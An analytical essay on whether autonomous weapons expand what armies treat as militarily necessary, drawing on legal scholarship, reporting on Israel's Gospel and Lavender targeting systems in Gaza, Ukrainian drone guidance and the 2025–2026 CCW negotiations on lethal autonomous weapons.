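Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that machines will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers. He says critics compare robots with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, when decades of psychological research show that bias, fear and exhaustion distort people's decisions in combat. He thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they make it easier for democracies to go to war, but points out that most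 weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

Aircraft and guided bombs also expanded what armies could consider necessary, so someone could fairly object to singling out robots. But anyone who makes this objection accepts that new weapons can have this effect. Kerr and Szilagyi could add that people still had to choose each target for earlier weapons, which limited the effect.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines, and they want to judge these systems by what the systems actually do. Their example is Project Maven, an American system that finds and proposes targets and lets a person approve up to 80 an hour. They conclude that armies are buying speed and volume, that human approval is becoming mechanical, and that war will probably become less humane. When a person approves each target,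 Maven is a decision-support system, so it is indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. It does suggest that armies value new targeting technology partly because it lets them attack more.

Heller answered in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He would allow an autonomous weapon only in combat situations where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and the state would have to prove this. He expects machines to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a crowded city. He says there is "no question" that IHL "authorizes as much violence as it restrains", though he knows of no better way to restrain violence short of renouncing war.

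This concession fits Kerr's claim that obeying the law wouldn't be enough. Heller's test compares a machine with a soldier in the same situation, regardless of whether the army would have sent the soldier at all. A machine that makes half as many mistakes as the soldier passes even on a mission that commanders would previously have rejected as too dangerous.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even assuming they follow the law better than people. IHL permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. The paper's main example is George Orwell, who could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War but declined because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that without human control over individual attacks, armies could use "the full extent of permissible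 force, all the time, against all legitimate targets".

Their argument is close to the force-multiplier thesis, but the danger they describe arises even if what seems necessary and lawful doesn't change, because armies would use more of the force that the law already allows. If both arguments are right, the effects would add up.

"All the time" is probably an exaggeration. A commander can give a machine a short target list, a small area and little ammunition, so humans can still exercise some restraint before launch. But the chance that somebody will change their mind at the last moment disappears. Heller doubts that this chance is worth much, because the same soldiers who sometimes show mercy also panic or take revenge. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection, and that engineers might build restraint into the machines, but see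 few signs that states plan to do so.

### The premises after these objections

None of these writers denies that autonomous weapons will make new operations possible. The claim that what armies can do shapes what counts as necessary needs a qualification, because new abilities can also make existing methods unnecessarily harsh. Wood argues this convincingly for cases where the objective is fixed, but he gives no reason to expect armies to keep their objectives fixed.

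States can ban weapons and must review them, and the duty of precaution becomes more demanding as weapons improve, so the claim that the law simply accepts whatever technology armies bring to it is too strong. Kerr and Szilagyi can still defend the narrower claim that none of these checks requires anyone to ask how owning a weapon will change an army's idea of what it needs.

Kerr and Szilagyi's conclusion is strongest as a claim about total force, because better weapons can increase the number of lawful targets even as each attack becomes less harmful. The claim that commanders will accept more civilian deaths in each attack is much weaker, because commanders would have to overvalue their targets and military lawyers would have to accept the inflated values as reasonable. Schmitt's margin of judgement allows for this, but whether it happens depends on how armies behave.

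## What targeting practice and state policy show so far

A rise in civilian deaths after an army acquires new technology would support Kerr and Szilagyi's thesis only if the technology led the army to attack more often, value its targets more highly or accept more civilian harm for the same gain. A government that has just suffered a terrible attack may order all three changes while using the weapons it already has.

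The ideal test would be an army that receives a new targeting system halfway through a war while its orders stay the same. In real wars, other things change too, but the order of events can still help identify causes. If commanders relax their limits on civilian harm before anyone relies on a new system, the system is unlikely to be the main cause of that change.

### How practice changes what seems acceptable

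Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, argue that states make norms about force, meaning standards of what is appropriate, by developing, testing and using weapons as well as by negotiating treaties. Nobody involved has to intend a change. If armies do something often enough in the same way, it can start to look normal, even before diplomats have discussed it.

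Their main example is the armed drone. No treaty bans drones, so their lawfulness depends on how states use them. Bode and Huelss argue that having drones made targeted killing, the planned killing of a particular person, seem acceptable to some states. To justify their strikes, these states offered new interpretations of legal standards such as imminence, which concerns how close an attack must be before a state may use force in self-defence. States now agree less about what those standards mean than they did ten years ago.

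The American case fits this account but also shows how hard it is to isolate a weapon's effect. In July 2001 the US ambassador to Israel publicly opposed Israel's targeted killings. By the end of 2002 an American drone had killed an al-Qaeda suspect in Yemen. Between these events the United States had armed its drones, but it had also suffered the attacks of 11 September.

Bode and Huelss's account is broader than the force-multiplier thesis, because an army can come to see a strike as acceptable without thinking it necessary. The standards that drones unsettled also mostly concern when a state may resort to force, which IHL doesn't regulate. The norms they study form outside the law, whereas Kerr and Szilagyi's thesis requires the change to enter the law through terms like military advantage. The two accounts could still be connected through the reasonable commander, since what armies do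 routinely affects what seems reasonable.

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects AI to change the law differently. A commander can judge that a strike would cause excessive harm without naming a number, but software can apply that standard only after someone translates it into data and thresholds. Vestner argues that targeting therefore becomes more mechanical, and that the law will plausibly become more objective, including on how much civilian harm is excessive and which precautions are feasible.

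If he is right, commanders will have less leeway, which leaves less room for an inflated sense of necessity to affect the law. But once an army writes down a number, officers may treat it as standing permission and stop weighing each strike.

### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel's bombing of Gaza is probably the best-documented case of an army using AI to find targets on a large scale. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Another, Lavender, rates how likely individuals are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Much of the public evidence comes from Israeli officers who spoke to journalists anonymously.

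Yuval Abraham described the Gospel in *"A mass assassination factory"* (2023), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. He cited Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023. Kochavi had said that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, but that its new system produced 100 a day in the May 2021 war, and that the army attacked half of them.

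Abraham also gave the number of targets Israel attacked in each of its recent wars in Gaza. Dividing each number by the length of the war gives a rough daily rate.

| War | Days | Targets attacked | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 190 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 105 to 120 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 135 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 430 |

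The Israeli army could already find targets far faster in 2021, but it attacked fewer per day than in 2012. The rate tripled only in 2023, after Hamas and its allies had killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October. This pattern does not fit a simple version of the thesis well, although the wars differed in many ways and an army can count one site as several targets.

Patrick Kingsley and colleagues reported in the New York Times in December 2024 that Israel's military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each. The order covered strikes on ordinary fighters, who had not been a priority in earlier wars. In those wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more. After 7 October,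 senior commanders approved a few strikes that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians.

Abraham's second investigation, *"Lavender"* (2024), relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who told him that the army had previously put only senior commanders on its list of people to kill at home. After 7 October it decided to include every member of Hamas's military wing. Officers couldn't research tens of thousands of people by hand, so the army turned to software, and at one point Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, after a check of several hundred names found that 90% were correct, the army gave officers general permission to rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure it belonged to a man.

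If both reports are right, the order that loosened the limits came about two weeks before the army approved general reliance on Lavender. The decision to target junior fighters also came first, and it created the demand for automation. Kerr and Szilagyi describe nearly the reverse, in which a new ability creates a new need. Commanders could also evidently tighten the limits without giving up the technology. Kingsley and colleagues found that from November 2023 the army tightened some of its rules, and halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no immediate threat.

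But the technology probably increased the orders' effect. Permission to endanger 20 civilians for each junior fighter has little effect if analysts can find only a few such fighters a week. Leaders who know that software can find many targets may also be more willing to order the policy. No published evidence settles whether that knowledge influenced anyone on 7 October.

Abraham's sources also described something closer to a need created by an ability. The air force got through its prepared targets quickly, and commanders pressed intelligence officers to supply more. One source said that on days with too few targets, the army lowered the Lavender score at which it would attack someone. An army that can strike hundreds of targets a day may come to treat a shortage of targets as a problem to solve. But the pressure could also have come from a government that wanted to destroy Hamas as fast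 as possible.

There is little sign that officers came to value each target more highly. According to Abraham, they used unguided bombs on junior fighters because they didn't want to waste expensive ones on unimportant people, yet they accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each fighter. This looks much more like a fall in standards than a rise in perceived advantage. Kerr and Szilagyi's argument explains a fall in standards less well than it explains the other ways an army might come to use more force.

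The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must check each target independently and that officers assess the proportionality of each strike individually. It told the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, in what it called an unprecedented conflict, but that its forces had followed the law.

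The Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems, so people still approved the attacks and others carried them out. Officers also set the score at which a person counted as suspicious. An approval that takes 20 seconds may not be much of a safeguard, but an officer could still refuse a name, and an autonomous weapon would remove that last check.

### Evidence from weapons themselves

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use enormous numbers of drones and jam each other's radio links. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that software which steers a drone through the last part of its flight raises its success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. One or two drones can then do the work of eight or nine, which makes many more attacks possible. But a pilot typically still picks the target before the software takes over, and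 much of the fighting is between soldiers at the front. The figures therefore support the first step of Kerr and Szilagyi's argument but provide little evidence about the effects on civilians.

The ICRC (2026) sees a more general trend towards looser constraints on where armies use autonomous weapons and what they attack with them. It warns that this trend, together with swarms and AI in targeting, could erode the limits that IHL sets. Kerr and Szilagyi predicted this kind of change, though armies fighting for survival might have loosened those constraints anyway.

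### What states agreed in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two years on what its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called "the elaboration of an international instrument" (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The agreement does not settle whether the new rules will be legally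 binding.

A binding treaty could still rely almost entirely on existing law. AFP quotes Thöni saying the talks should work out which weapons "can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states can only regulate. This two-tier approach has wide support, including from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC (2026) says it wants to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and doesn't aim to ban them all.

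A group of government experts wrote a text on lethal autonomous weapons between 2024 and 2026. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits the use of such weapons if they are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with IHL, but armies may not lawfully use those anyway. Kerr's warning was about killer robots that do comply. For those, the draft mostly repeats the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

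One measure in the draft would restrain the amount of force more directly. Under it, states should limit the scale of an operation, including its area, its duration and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". The number of engagements is what matters in the earlier example of an army that goes from ten strikes a month to a hundred. But the measure is meant to keep the effects of each operation predictable, and an army could comply with it while launching many small operations.

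The December draft also said that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used", which is almost word for word the claim of technological neutrality that Kerr and Szilagyi doubted. On 3 September 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a version without the reference to technology. He explained that some rules concern specific weapons and don't apply to others, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He was correcting a legal point, and didn't suggest that the general rules might protect civilians less well against a new weapon.

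The chair cut another paragraph, which said that states shall refrain from making, acquiring or stockpiling lethal autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. Some delegations objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut. A rule on acquisition suits Kerr and Szilagyi's argument better than a rule on use, but this one would have let states stockpile any weapon they could use lawfully.

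The experts adopted their report by consensus the next day. At a meeting later that month, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions, and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Both statements are in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also argued that the weapons have advantages that could reduce harm under IHL, which is close to Schmitt's argument from precision.

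The strongest limits under discussion come from the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that has briefly carried soldiers but is carrying passengers again by the time a weapon hits it. The ICRC wants these additions so that the text "does not merely restate the provisions of IHL".

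The lorry full of shells would be off limits too, because only its use makes it a military objective. A commander could still attack it with a weapon that a person aims, but couldn't send a swarm to hunt for every lorry of that type, however badly the campaign seemed to need it. These proposals would therefore do much of what Kerr and Szilagyi think IHL can't do by itself, by ruling out some options before anyone sees them as necessary. They wouldn't stop an army from attacking far more tanks and radars, with whatever harm that causes to people nearby.

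US policy relies mainly on procedure. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, and the department can rewrite its own rules. Reviewers could consider how having a weapon would change what commanders think they need, but the directive doesn't require them to.

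### Asaro and the Martens Clause

In the chapter after Kerr and Szilagyi's in *Robot Law*, Peter Asaro argues that the law already contains grounds for a ban. He relies on customary law and on the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Friedrich von Martens proposed for the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. Under the clause, where the treaty has no specific rule, people remain protected by principles from established usage and from "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". According to Sousa e Silva's 2016 review, Asaro believes that humanitarian law opposes any use of robots in war without meaningful human control.

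Sousa e Silva contrasts this with the previous chapter's more open-ended conclusion. Asaro also gives a different reason for going beyond the specific rules. Kerr and Szilagyi worry about what those rules will permit once armies have the weapons, while Asaro argues that a machine that kills without human control already violates the principles behind the rules. His objection would hold even if the weapons never increased the amount of force used.

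The clause is a weak basis for a complete ban. Sousa e Silva notes that scholars disagree about what it means. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called it an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but in the same opinion the court found no comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons. The experts' December 2025 draft repeats the clause almost in full. Several states that accepted the draft's wording reject a ban, so they evidently don't read the clause as Asaro does.

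Public conscience can also change. If Bode and Huelss are right that using a weapon makes it seem normal, Asaro's argument will weaken each year that armies use autonomous weapons and the public gets used to them.
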